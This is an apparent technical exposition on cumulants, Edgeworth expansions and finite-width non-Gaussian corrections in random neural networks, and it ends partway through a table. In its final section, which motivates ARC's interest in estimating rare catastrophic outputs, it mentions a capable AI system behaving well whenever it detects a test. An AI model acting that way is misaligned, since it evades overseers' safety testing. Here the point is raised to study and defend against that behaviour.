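Unlike cumulants, central moments (the averages of $(X-\mu)^k$) of order four and above do not generally add when independent variables are summed. Two independent standard Gaussians each have a fourth central moment of 3, but their sum has one of 12. The fourth cumulant is zero for all three variables.

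A constant is independent of everything, so adding a bias to a neuron changes its mean but none of its higher cumulants. Multiplying $X$ by $c$ multiplies $\kappa_k$ by $c^k$, since the factor comes out of each of the $k$ slots.

Joint cumulants can also detect dependence that covariances miss. The counterexample in the previous section had two neurons $A$ and $B$, each equal to the same standard Gaussian $X$ times its own random sign. Their covariance is zero, but

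$$\kappa[A,A,B,B] = \mathbb{E}[A^2B^2]-\mathbb{E}[A^2]\,\mathbb{E}[B^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[AB]^2 = 3-1-0 = 2.$$

This term appears six times in the expansion of $\kappa_4(A+B)$, once for each choice of the two slots that hold $A$. The other terms vanish, so $\kappa_4(A+B) = 12$, whereas it would be zero for two independent Gaussians.

### Skewness, excess kurtosis and a sum of ReLUs

To compare distributions with different scales, divide each cumulant by the matching power of the standard deviation $\sigma$. The third and fourth cumulants then become the skewness and the excess kurtosis:

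$$\lambda_3 = \frac{\kappa_3}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \lambda_4 = \frac{\kappa_4}{\sigma^4} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3.$$

Skewness is zero for any symmetric distribution with a finite third moment, and is usually positive when the right tail is longer than the left. A distribution with positive excess kurtosis usually has more probability far from the mean than a Gaussian of the same variance. The excess kurtosis of $A+B$ above is $12/2^2 = 3$.

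As a full example, take $X = \max(Z,0)$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. Its moments are half the absolute moments of $Z$:

$$m_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.3989,\qquad m_2 = \tfrac12,\qquad m_3 = \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.7979,\qquad m_4 = \tfrac32.$$

Substituting these into the formulas above gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa_2 &= 0.5 - 0.1592 \approx 0.341,\\
\kappa_3 &= 0.7979 - 0.5984 + 0.1270 \approx 0.326,\\
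\kappa_4 &= 1.5 - 1.2732 - 0.75 + 0.9549 - 0.1520 \approx 0.280.
\end{aligned}$$

The skewness is therefore about 1.64 and the excess kurtosis about 2.41. The variable is far from Gaussian, as expected, because it equals zero half the time and is never negative.

Now add up $n$ independent copies, each with weight $1/\sqrt n$. By additivity and the scaling rule,

$$\kappa_k\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n X_j\Big) = n\cdot n^{-k/2}\,\kappa_k(X) = n^{1-k/2}\,\kappa_k(X).$$

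The variance does not change with $n$, the third cumulant shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the fourth shrinks like $1/n$. For variables with finite moments, this formula implies the central limit theorem, because every cumulant above the second goes to zero as $n$ grows.

| Number of ReLUs $n$ | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 2.41 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.103 | 0.0094 |
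| 4,096 | 0.026 | 0.0006 |

*Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* (Antognini, 2019) derives the same exponent by repeated doubling. Adding two independent copies of a random variable and dividing by $\sqrt2$ multiplies the $k$-th cumulant by $2^{1-k/2}$. A sum of $n$ terms takes $\log_2 n$ doublings, which together multiply the cumulant by $n^{1-k/2}$.

Unlike in this example, a real neuron has unequal weights of both signs. With weights $w_j$, the sum has $k$-th cumulant $\kappa_k(X)\sum_j w_j^k$. The positive and negative terms partly cancel when $k$ is odd but not when $k$ is even, so the skewness is smaller than the table suggests. The neurons feeding into a real neuron are also slightly dependent, which adds joint cumulants to this formula.

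### From cumulants back to a density

Knowing that the skewness is 0.103 is not much use unless we can turn it into a statement about probabilities. The standard tool for this is the Edgeworth series, which multiplies a Gaussian density by a correction built from Hermite polynomials. These polynomials come from differentiating the standard Gaussian density $g(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$:

$$\mathrm{He}_k(z)\,g(z) = (-1)^k\,\frac{d^k}{dz^k}\,g(z).$$

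We need two Hermite polynomials beyond the four listed in the previous section, $\mathrm{He}_4 = z^4-6z^2+3$ and $\mathrm{He}_6 = z^6-15z^4+45z^2-15$. Because the polynomials are orthogonal and $\mathrm{He}_0 = 1$, every one after $\mathrm{He}_0$ has average zero under a standard Gaussian. For a non-Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\mathrm{He}_3$ is the skewness and the average of $\mathrm{He}_4$ is the excess kurtosis.

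To derive the series, standardize the variable to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write $\lambda_k = \kappa_k/\sigma^k$ at every order. Its generating function with $it$ in place of $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{itX}\big] = e^{-t^2/2}\,\exp\Big(\lambda_3\frac{(it)^3}{3!}+\lambda_4\frac{(it)^4}{4!}+\cdots\Big).$$

Expand the second exponential as a power series, which produces terms of the form $(it)^k e^{-t^2/2}$. An inverse Fourier transform turns the left side into the density and each of these terms into $\mathrm{He}_k(z)\,g(z)$. The result is

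$$p(z) = g(z)\Big[1+\frac{\lambda_3}{6}\mathrm{He}_3(z)+\frac{\lambda_4}{24}\mathrm{He}_4(z)+\frac{\lambda_3^2}{72}\mathrm{He}_6(z)+\cdots\Big].$$

For a sum of $n$ independent terms, $\lambda_3$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, while $\lambda_4$ and $\lambda_3^2$ are both of order $1/n$. The Edgeworth series therefore groups the $\lambda_4$ and $\lambda_3^2$ terms. The older Gram–Charlier series orders terms by polynomial degree, which separates these two corrections even though they are of the same order. Blinnikov and Moessner (1997), in *Expansions for nearly Gaussian distributions*, compared the two series and found the Edgeworth series much more reliable.

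The corrections don't change the total probability, the mean or the variance, because $\mathrm{He}_3$ and the higher Hermite polynomials are orthogonal to all polynomials of degree two or less. For the 256 ReLUs, the density within one standard deviation of the mean stays within 4% of the Gaussian density. It is about 31% higher than the Gaussian density at three standard deviations above the mean, and about 31% lower at three below. The polynomials grow at large $|z|$, so a given skewness has a larger relative effect far from the mean.

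Antognini tested the series on random networks with one hidden layer, averaging over weights at a fixed input. The weight distribution was symmetric around zero, so the odd cumulants vanish and the first correction is the $\mathrm{He}_4$ term. For 128 ReLUs and uniformly distributed weights, the cumulant formulas predict an excess kurtosis of 0.027 and a cumulative probability that differs from the Gaussian one by at most about 0.0006. Antognini drew 100 million networks, enough to resolve a difference this small, and the measured difference had the predicted shape. Across networks with 8 to 148 neurons, its size scaled as the width to the power −1.07. The predicted exponent was −1, and most of the mismatch came from the narrowest networks. *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (Naveh, Ben David and colleagues, 2021) uses the same leading term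 for the joint distribution of a network's outputs at several inputs, with a joint fourth cumulant in place of $\lambda_4$.

### Where the series fails

A truncated Edgeworth series can be negative. If we keep only the skewness term for the 256 ReLUs, the bracket falls below zero at about 4.14 standard deviations below the mean, where the true density is a little over a quarter of the Gaussian one. Adding the two terms of order $1/n$ raises the bracket to 0.28 at that point and makes it positive everywhere. The corrected density is therefore positive even for negative sums, which are impossible for ReLUs and which for $n=256$ lie more than 10.9 standard deviations below the mean.

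Sellentin and colleagues stress that the approximation improves as $n$ grows with the number of terms held fixed, but that adding terms at a fixed $n$ almost always leads to divergence eventually. Blinnikov and Moessner state that the Gram–Charlier arrangement converges only if the density falls faster than $e^{-z^2/4}$. The density of the sum of ReLUs falls too slowly at every $n$. Far to the right, it falls like the density of the sum of the Gaussian inputs, but each ReLU has variance 0.341 and each input has variance 1, so in standardized units the decay is roughly $e^{-0.17z^2}$. For large $n$ this tail has so little weight that the first few terms are still accurate.

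Blinnikov and Moessner illustrated the problem with sums of $\nu$ squared Gaussians, whose skewness is $\sqrt{8/\nu}$. For $\nu=2$, where the skewness is 2, the Edgeworth series was usable only over a small range and broke down when they included many terms. It worked much better for $\nu=20$, where the skewness is 0.63. Even for $\nu=2$, the last term they kept correctly indicated the size of the error. *Constrained probability distributions of correlation functions* (2011) gives an example from cosmology in which stopping at third order gave the best fit, even though it produced negative probabilities, and further terms distorted the center of the distribution.

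Sellentin and colleagues used this behavior to choose where to truncate the series. They estimate the error of each truncation from the first terms it omits, then pick the truncation with the smallest estimated error. On known test distributions, the estimates followed the true errors closely, and sometimes the best choice was the plain Gaussian. However, their measure of error adds up absolute differences in density, so a tenfold error far out in the tail barely changes the total.

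The theorems behind the series have the same weakness. For a sum of $n$ independent terms, keeping the corrections up to order $1/n$ leaves an error in the density that is small compared with $1/n$, uniformly in $z$. At $n=256$, $1/n$ is about 0.004, while the Gaussian density at five standard deviations is 0.0000015. So this kind of bound does not guarantee the relative accuracy needed to estimate rare outputs.

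Most of these theorems also assume Cramér's condition, as *Assessing the Distribution Consistency of Sequential Data* (2009) notes. The condition requires $|\mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]|$ to stay below some number less than 1 for all large $t$. It rules out variables such as coin flips, whose sums change in fixed steps that a smooth series cannot match. According to *New Edgeworth-type expansions with finite sample guarantees* (2020), the condition holds whenever part of the distribution has a density. ReLU outputs satisfy it because the positive half of their distribution has a density. The other half is at exactly zero, so the sum of 256 ReLUs is zero with probability $2^{-256}$ and has no density, but the version of the series for cumulative probabilities still applies.

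Finally, two different distributions can have exactly the same cumulants at every order. The standard example is the log-normal distribution, the distribution of $e^Z$ for a standard Gaussian $Z$. Multiply its density $f(x)$ by $1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi\log x)$, which makes it visibly wavy. The $k$-th moment changes by

$$\frac12\int_0^\infty x^k f(x)\sin(2\pi\log x)\,dx = \frac12\,e^{k^2/2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} g(v)\,\sin\big(2\pi(v+k)\big)\,dv = 0,$$

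where $v = \log x - k$. The integral vanishes because $k$ is a whole number, so the sine is just $\sin(2\pi v)$, an odd function. No list of moments or cumulants, however long, can distinguish the wavy density from the smooth one.

For a fixed ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, the full set of cumulants does determine the output distribution. Without biases, the output is at most a constant times the length of the input vector, so its tails are no heavier than Gaussian and the average of $e^{tX}$ is finite for every $t$, which is enough for the cumulants to determine the distribution. They may not determine it when we average over the weights, because outputs then contain products of one weight from each layer, and the moments of a product of three independent Gaussians already fail to determine its distribution.

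## How large the departures from a Gaussian are at finite width

A finite-width neuron is slightly non-Gaussian whether we redraw the weights or the inputs. When we redraw the weights, symmetry makes most of its cumulants exactly zero, and the rest have one simple cause. Nearly all the cumulants over inputs are nonzero, and their signs depend on the particular network.

### One random variance shared by a whole layer

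Over weights, a finite-width layer is a mixture of Gaussians, because its neurons share a covariance $\widehat K$ that varies from network to network. At a single input, $\widehat K$ is just the variance that all the neurons in the layer have in common:

$$\widehat K = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n x_j^2,$$

where the $x_j$ are the activations in the layer before.

To get the cumulants of a neuron $z$, average over its incoming weights first and then over the earlier ones:

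$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{itz}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t^2\widehat K/2}\big].$$

After taking logarithms, the left side generates the cumulants of $z$, and the right side generates the cumulants of $\widehat K$ with $-t^2/2$ as the variable. Matching powers of $t$ gives

$$\kappa_{2k}(z) = (2k-1)!!\;\kappa_k(\widehat K), \qquad (2k-1)!! = 1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2k-1),$$

while every odd cumulant of $z$ is zero. The fourth cumulant of a neuron is therefore three times the variance of $\widehat K$, and the sixth is 15 times its third cumulant.

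The sizes follow from $\widehat K$ being an average over $n$ neurons. The $k$-th cumulant of an average of $n$ independent terms is proportional to $n\cdot n^{-k} = n^{1-k}$. The activations are slightly dependent, but Hanin proved that the dependence is too weak to change the exponent. So the $2k$-th cumulant of a neuron is of order $n^{1-k}$, which is $1/n$ for the fourth and $1/n^2$ for the sixth. The theorem assumes a fixed depth and an activation function with some derivative that grows at most polynomially. It also covers joint cumulants of several neurons at several inputs.

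We can work out the constant for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If the first-layer pre-activations have variance 1, each term $2x_j^2$ has mean 1 and mean square 6, so its variance is 5. The variance of $\widehat K$ is then $5/n$, and the excess kurtosis of the output is $15/n$. Dividing by 24 gives the coefficient of $\mathrm{He}_4$ in the Edgeworth series, $5/(8n)$, which matches the worked example in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (Celli, 2026). At width 128 the excess kurtosis is 0.117, more than four times the 0.027 in Antognini's networks, because Gaussian weights take large values more often than the uniform weights used there.

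Because two neurons in the same layer share $\widehat K$, their squares are correlated even though the neurons themselves are not:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1^2, z_2^2) = \kappa[z_1,z_1,z_2,z_2] = \mathrm{Var}(\widehat K).$$

This is the size of the dependence that Neal overlooked, and it equals one third of a single neuron's fourth cumulant.

Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, give the exact formula for the joint cumulant of the outputs for any list of $2k$ neurons and inputs. The formula sums over all ways to split the list into pairs so that both members of each pair have the same neuron. Each such split contributes the joint cumulant of the corresponding entries of the random covariance $\widehat K(a,b)$. If some neuron appears an odd number of times, no such split exists and the cumulant is zero. The AI model Claude found the shorter of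 the paper's two proofs. That proof conditions on the previous layer, which leaves covariances as the only nonzero cumulants, so only partitions into pairs contribute.

### The deep linear network

The effect of depth is easiest to see in a linear network, where $\phi(z)=z$, with weights of variance $1/n$. The output is still not Gaussian over the weights, because it contains products of weights from different layers.

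Given $\widehat K$, the neurons in a layer are $\sqrt{\widehat K}$ times independent standard Gaussians $G_1,\ldots,G_n$. In the next layer, therefore,

$$\widehat K_{\text{next}} = \widehat K\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n G_j^2.$$

The new factor is independent of $\widehat K$ and has mean 1 and mean square $1+2/n$. After $L$ hidden layers, the mean square of $\widehat K$ is $(1+2/n)^L$ times its squared mean. A Gaussian's fourth moment is three times its squared variance, so the relative fourth-order correction is

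$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{3\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]^2}-1 = \Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^L-1.$$

At width 256 this is about 3% for four hidden layers and 28% for 32. The excess kurtosis is three times as large.

The same argument works for ReLU at a single input, since ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number. The factor becomes $\tfrac2n\sum_j \max(G_j,0)^2$, which has mean square $1+5/n$. It fluctuates more because about half of its terms are zero. These formulas were known before Nica and Ortmann's paper, and they give the following corrections at width 256:

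| Hidden layers $L$ | Linear, exact | Linear, $2L/n$ | ReLU, exact | ReLU, $5L/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 13% | 12.5% | 36% | 31% |
| 32 | 28% | 25% | 86% | 62.5% |

For ReLU, the correlation between the squares of two neurons in the same layer is about 0.04 at four hidden layers and 0.19 at 32. The mean of $\widehat K$ does not change, so the $2/n$ rule preserves the variance at a single input exactly at any width. The covariance between a ReLU neuron's values at two different inputs generally changes by an amount of order $1/n$.

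Higher cumulants of the linear network grow faster with depth. The mean cube of the factor is $(1+2/n)(1+4/n)$. If $\widehat K$ has mean 1, its third cumulant after $L$ hidden layers is therefore

$$\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^L\Big(1+\frac4n\Big)^L - 3\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^L + 2 \;\approx\; \frac{12L^2-4L}{n^2}.$$

It has an extra factor of $1/n$ compared with the variance, but also an extra factor of $L$.

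Nica and Ortmann also solved the linear network exactly for several inputs. For two perpendicular inputs $a$ and $b$, scaled so that every neuron has variance 1, a calculation to order $1/n$ gives zero covariance between the square of one neuron at $a$ and the square of another neuron at $b$. Their solution gives a covariance of about $L(L-1)/n^2$. At width 256, this is only 0.0002 with four hidden layers but 0.016 with 32.

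### Hanin's hierarchy and the effective depth

For a general activation function, the variance does not factor out so neatly, but conditioning on the previous layer still gives a recursion. Let $c = n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, and let $f(K)=c\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(\sqrt K Z)^2]$ be the infinite-width map from one layer's variance to the next. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K_{\text{next}}) = \frac{T}{n} + f'(K)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K) + O(n^{-2}),$$

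where $T$ is the variance of $c\,\phi(z)^2$ for a Gaussian $z$ with variance $K$. The term $T/n$ is the new fluctuation that comes from averaging over only $n$ neurons. The term with $f'(K)^2$ is the fluctuation already present in the layer before, multiplied by the sensitivity of the map. Sho Yaida derived this recursion in 2020 with physicists' methods, and Hanin proved it, along with its counterparts for the sixth and eighth cumulants.

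This recursion closes at leading order in $1/n$ because the higher cumulants are smaller. The mean of $\phi(z)^4$, for instance, depends in general on cumulants of $z$ of every order, but the sixth cumulant is of order $1/n^2$, so it cannot affect the leading $1/n$ term of the fourth. Hanin proved more generally that, to leading order in $1/n$, the cumulants of order $k$ in one layer depend only on cumulants of order at most $k$ in the layer before. The equations up to any chosen order therefore form a complete set, with coefficients that depend only on $\phi$ and the infinite-width kernel. Hanin calls this structure a perturbatively solvable hierarchy.

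For ReLU with weight variance $2/n$, $f'(K)=1$ and $T=5K^2$, so each layer adds $5/n$ to the relative variance of $\widehat K$, which gives the first-order column of the table. For tanh with weight variance $1/n$, the relative variance grows much more slowly, as about $\tfrac23 L/n$. This is partly because tanh shrinks pre-activations more than usual in networks where they happen to be large, which cancels some of the fluctuation. Hanin also solved the recursions for the sixth and eighth cumulants for tanh. Relative to the third and fourth powers of the variance, respectively, they grow like $(L/n)^2$ and $(L/n)^3$.

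In all these examples, the departure from a Gaussian depends on depth and width mainly through the ratio $L/n$, which Hanin calls the effective depth. At a single input, a ReLU network with 4 hidden layers of width 256 is about as far from Gaussian as one with 32 hidden layers of width 2,048, and both have a fourth-order correction of about 8%.

If the width and depth of a ReLU network grow together with $L/n$ approaching a constant $\xi$, a neuron's value at a fixed input converges to

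$$\sqrt K\;Z_1\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac54\xi+\sqrt{\tfrac54\xi}\;Z_2\Big),$$

where $K$ is the neuron's variance and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. The exponential is a random scale that differs between networks. Its effect on the fourth moment is a factor of $e^{5\xi}$, the limit of $(1+5/n)^L$. At $\xi=1/8$, as with 32 layers of width 256, one standard deviation of $Z_2$ changes the scale by a factor of about 1.5. The limit is not Gaussian for any positive $\xi$, so the Gaussian process theorem needs the depth to stay fixed, or at least to grow more slowly than the width. Hanin conjectures that other well-initialized networks have a limit of this kind too.

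### Feynman diagrams

With several inputs, these recursions have many terms and are slow to derive by hand. Particle physicists have the same problem when they expand around a Gaussian, and they track the terms with Feynman diagrams, graphs that each stand for one algebraic expression. In 2024, Banta and colleagues worked out diagram rules for the pre-activations of a random network. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) extends the method to the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small step of gradient descent changes the outputs.

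In the recursion for $\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K)$, the variance of an average over $n$ neurons is a double sum with a prefactor of $1/n^2$. The $n$ terms in which both indices refer to the same neuron are of order 1 and together contribute $T/n$. In the other roughly $n^2$ terms, the two neurons are linked only through the previous layer's joint fourth cumulant, which is of order $1/n$, so their sum also contributes at order $1/n$. Each case corresponds to one diagram. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2026) uses similar counting for random orthogonal weight matrices and also finds a fourth-order term of order $1/n$.

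Guillen and colleagues prove that their rules extend to every order in $1/n$. They also solved the first-order equations numerically for networks with GELU activations and compared the results with up to a million sampled networks. At the fourth layer, the corrected covariance between a neuron's values at two inputs closely matched the sampled covariance for widths above about 20. This is good evidence that the $1/n$ expansion works at small widths, although a covariance gives little information about the shape of the distribution.

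Banta and colleagues used their diagrams to show that if the weight variance keeps the infinite-width kernel from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth, it does the same for the higher cumulants at each order in $1/n$. Guillen and colleagues proved the corresponding result for cumulants that involve the tangent kernel. The growth in powers of $L/n$ still remains, and no choice of weight variance in a ReLU network removes it.

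### The para-Gaussian approximation

Even an accurate fourth cumulant does not by itself guarantee an accurate distribution. Nica and Ortmann supply the missing theorem. For a neuron with variance 1, their para-Gaussian density is the Gaussian density multiplied by

$$1+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,\mathrm{He}_4(z),$$

the first correction in the Edgeworth series when the odd cumulants are zero. With several neurons or inputs, joint fourth cumulants and multivariate Hermite polynomials take the place of $\kappa_4$ and $\mathrm{He}_4$.

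The theorem measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It holds for a fixed depth and fixed, finite sets of inputs and neurons, provided the infinite-width kernel is non-degenerate on those inputs. The Gaussian with the network's exact covariance is then within $O(1/n)$ of the true joint distribution, and the para-Gaussian approximation is within $O(1/n^2)$.

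A one-dimensional version of the argument shows why. Let $g_s(z)$ be the Gaussian density with variance $s$, which satisfies $\partial g_s/\partial s = \tfrac12\,\partial^2 g_s/\partial z^2$. The true density is the average of $g_{\widehat K}(z)$ over networks. Expand it around the mean variance, taken to be 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_{\widehat K}(z)\big] = g_1(z) + \frac12\,\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K)\cdot\frac14\,\frac{\partial^4 g_1}{\partial z^4} + \cdots$$

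The first-order term vanishes because $\widehat K-1$ has mean zero. The fourth derivative equals $\mathrm{He}_4(z)\,g_1(z)$, and its coefficient is $\mathrm{Var}(\widehat K)/8=\kappa_4/24$, which gives exactly the para-Gaussian correction. The omitted terms involve third and higher moments of $\widehat K-1$ and are of order $1/n^2$.

Celli had already proved a more general bound. For any whole number $m$, a long enough Edgeworth expansion has a total variation error of order $n^{-m}$, with a matching lower bound, so this rate is the best possible for that expansion. Celli's series starts from the infinite-width kernel, so it needs an extra second-order Hermite term whenever the finite-width covariance differs from that kernel. Nica and Ortmann remove this term by starting from the finite-width covariance. They also give recursions that compute the covariance and the fourth cumulants layer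 by layer.

For a ReLU network with four hidden layers of width 256, the excess kurtosis is 0.24. Correcting the Gaussian for this kurtosis raises the density at zero by 3% and lowers it by at most 6%, at about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, so typical outputs are little affected. Nica and Ortmann tested the corrected density on ReLU networks of width 100, drawing nearly 17 million networks at each of several depths. It matched the sampled density more closely than the Gaussian did. In a separate test with linear networks of width 32, the largest discrepancies were in the tails.

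The theorem bounds the absolute error, as do the error bounds for sums of independent terms, so it does not guarantee relative accuracy for events much rarer than $1/n^2$, which is about 0.000015 at width 256.

### One fixed network with random inputs

With its weights fixed, a deep linear network is a single matrix applied to a Gaussian input, so its output is exactly Gaussian at every width and depth. The 28% correction describes how networks differ from one another, not the shape of any one network's output distribution. For a fixed network with Gaussian inputs, higher cumulants can come only from a nonlinearity.

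For a sum of $n$ independent ReLUs with equal weights, the skewness was $1.64/\sqrt n$. A real neuron's skewness is much smaller, because its weights have both signs. In the multilinear formula for its third cumulant, look first at the terms that contain the same activation three times, which add up to $\sum_a W_{ia}^3\,\kappa_3(x_a)$. Each cubed weight has a size of order $n^{-3/2}$. If all the weights were positive, the $n$ terms would add up to something of order $1/\sqrt n$. With random signs they mostly cancel, and their sum grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, which leaves a total of order

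$$\sqrt n\cdot n^{-3/2}=\frac1n.$$

For a second-layer neuron at width 256, these terms alone give a typical skewness of about 0.025, compared with 0.103 for equal positive weights. The terms with different indices contain smaller cumulants, but there are many more of them, so together they contribute at the same order.

Fourth powers are never negative, so the matching terms in the fourth cumulant do not cancel in this way. There are $n$ of them, each of order $n^{-2}$, so they sum to order $1/n$. Skewness and excess kurtosis are therefore both of order $1/n$. In the Edgeworth series, the $\mathrm{He}_3$ and $\mathrm{He}_4$ corrections are both of that order, while the $\lambda_3^2$ term is of order $1/n^2$.

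Wu and colleagues proved a general bound. They take the cumulants over inputs for fixed weights, square them, and then average over networks. For any $r$ neurons in a layer, not necessarily distinct,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\kappa[z_{i_1},\ldots,z_{i_r}]^2\Big]=\begin{cases}O(n^{2-r}) & \text{if every neuron appears an even number of times,}\\ O(n^{1-r}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Taking square roots gives typical sizes. A variance is of order 1, the covariance of two different neurons is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and every third cumulant is of order $1/n$. A fourth cumulant such as $\kappa[z_1,z_1,z_2,z_2]$ is of order $1/n$, while one with four different neurons is of order $n^{-3/2}$.

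The case $r=2$ contains the main idea of the proof. The covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_{a,b}W_{ia}W_{jb}\,\kappa[x_a,x_b]$, and its square contains four weights. The average of a product of independent mean-zero Gaussian weights is a sum over ways of pairing them, and a pair contributes only if it consists of the same weight twice. If $i\ne j$, each weight in one copy of the covariance has to pair with a weight in the other copy. This gives

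$$\mathbb{E}_W\big[\kappa[z_i,z_j]^2\big]=\frac{4}{n^2}\sum_{a,b}\kappa[x_a,x_b]^2.$$

The sum has $n$ diagonal terms of order 1 and about $n^2$ off-diagonal terms of order $1/n$, so it is of order $n$ and the mean square covariance is of order $1/n$. If $i=j$, the weights can also pair within each copy. This adds $\tfrac{4}{n^2}\big(\sum_a\kappa[x_a,x_a]\big)^2$, which is of order 1.

For general $r$, the square contains $2r$ weights, which contribute a factor of $(2/n)^r$. Wu and colleagues show that each group of cumulants connected by the pairings contributes at most a factor of order $n$. If every weight pairs within its own copy, which requires each neuron to appear an even number of times, the two copies can form separate groups, and the total can reach order $n^{2-r}$. Otherwise, some pair connects the two copies, and the total is at most of order $n^{1-r}$.

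The proof assumes a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect their main results to extend to general activation functions. The bounds are upper limits, and some cumulants are smaller. For example, in a tanh network without biases, every odd cumulant over inputs is zero because negating the input negates the output. Wu and colleagues use the bounds to decide which cumulants an estimation algorithm has to track.

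The sign reversal that makes a neuron's mean over weights zero also makes every cumulant over weights zero if the neuron appears in it an odd number of times. For the same cumulant taken over inputs, the reversal implies only that positive and negative values are equally likely across random draws of the weights. In a particular network, the cumulant over inputs is usually nonzero.

The table compares the two averages for a network of fixed depth without biases. The powers of $n$ in the right-hand column come from the upper bounds and give typical sizes across networks.

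| | Average over weights, input fixed | Average over inputs, weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of non-Gaussian behavior | Random covariance shared by the layer | Nonlinear activation function |
| Deep linear network | Not Gaussian | Exactly Gaussian |
| Mean of a neuron | 0 | $1$ |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Third cumulants | 0 | $n^{-1}$ |
| Fourth cumulant of one neuron, or of two neurons appearing twice each | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
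| Fourth cumulant of four different neurons | 0 | $n^{-3/2}$ |
| Order $2k$, every neuron appearing an even number of times | $n^{1-k}$ | $n^{1-k}$ |
| Order $r$, some neuron appearing an odd number of times | 0 | $n^{(1-r)/2}$ |

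## Why rare outputs depend on higher-order cumulants

At width 256, non-Gaussian corrections change the probability of a typical output by a few percent at most, but they can triple the probability of an output five standard deviations from the mean, or divide it by ten.

### The case for estimating very small probabilities

ARC studies such small probabilities because it is worried about rare catastrophic behavior in AI systems. Training minimizes the average loss over sampled inputs, where the loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. Wu and colleagues consider a dangerous event that is very rare but has a very high loss. Suppose it occurs on one input in 100 million and has a loss of a billion. It then adds 10 to the expected loss, but a training run on a million random inputs has only a 1% chance of including it. In the other 99% of runs, no example trains the network to avoid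 the event. An estimate computed from the weights could include the missing 10, and training could then reduce it. Wu and colleagues add that this would matter most if the inputs changed after training and made the event more common.

The usual remedy is to search for inputs that cause the event and train on those. ARC's researchers argue that this search can fail because there are too many possible inputs, or because a capable system behaves well whenever it detects a test. Such a system would probably fail to recognize a test occasionally, so its probability of causing harm during one would be tiny but still much larger than a harmless system's. Even a rough estimate of that probability could therefore be enough to distinguish the two. The proposal also needs an automatic check for whether an output is harmful, and ARC's researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how to build a reliable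 one.

### The tail formula

Take a neuron's value, standardize it to mean 0 and variance 1, and call the result $Z$. The Edgeworth series gives its approximate density as the Gaussian density $g$ times a correction. To get the probability of exceeding a threshold $x$, integrate the series from $x$ to infinity. The derivative of $\mathrm{He}_{k-1}(z)\,g(z)$ is $-\mathrm{He}_k(z)\,g(z)$, so each term integrates exactly:

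$$\int_x^\infty \mathrm{He}_k(z)\,g(z)\,dz = \mathrm{He}_{k-1}(x)\,g(x).$$

Write $Q(x)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $x$. Then

$$P(Z>x)\approx Q(x)+g(x)\Big[\frac{\lambda_3}{6}\,\mathrm{He}_2(x)+\frac{\lambda_4}{24}\,\mathrm{He}_3(x)+\frac{\lambda_3^2}{72}\,\mathrm{He}_5(x)\Big],$$

where $\lambda_3$ is the skewness, $\lambda_4$ is the excess kurtosis and $\mathrm{He}_5(x)=x^5-10x^3+15x$.

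The case for higher-order cumulants follows from comparing the two parts of this formula. The correction is small in absolute terms. With a skewness of 0.1, the skewness term changes $P(Z>x)$ by less than 0.007 at every threshold. But the Gaussian part becomes small too. For large $x$, $Q(x)$ is close to $g(x)/x$, so it shrinks slightly faster than the density. The correction contains the same factor $g(x)$, multiplied by a polynomial that grows with $x$. It therefore shrinks more slowly than the quantity it corrects, and the ratio of the two grows without limit:

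$$\frac{P(Z>x)}{Q(x)}\approx 1+\frac{\lambda_3x^3}{6}+\frac{\lambda_4x^4}{24}+\frac{\lambda_3^2x^6}{72}.$$

An error in the mean or variance has a similar effect. If the estimated mean is off by a small fraction $\delta$ of a standard deviation, the relative change in the tail probability is about $\delta x$. If the estimated variance is off by a fraction $\delta$, the relative change is about $\delta x^2/2$. In general, an error of $\delta$ in the cumulant of order $k$ causes a relative change of about $\delta x^k/k!$. At $x=5$, the factors multiplying $\delta$ are 5, 12.5, 21 and 26 for the first four orders. The mean and variance still take priority in practice, because the mean varies so much from one network to the next. Higher-order cumulants help only when the mean and variance are already accurate for the particular network.

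For a numerical check, take the sum of 400 independent exponential variables, each with density $e^{-v}$ for $v\ge0$. Its skewness is 0.1, its excess kurtosis is 0.015, and its tail probabilities are easy to compute. The table gives the probability that the sum falls beyond various thresholds, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

| | Above +3 | Above +5 | Below −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.00135 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |
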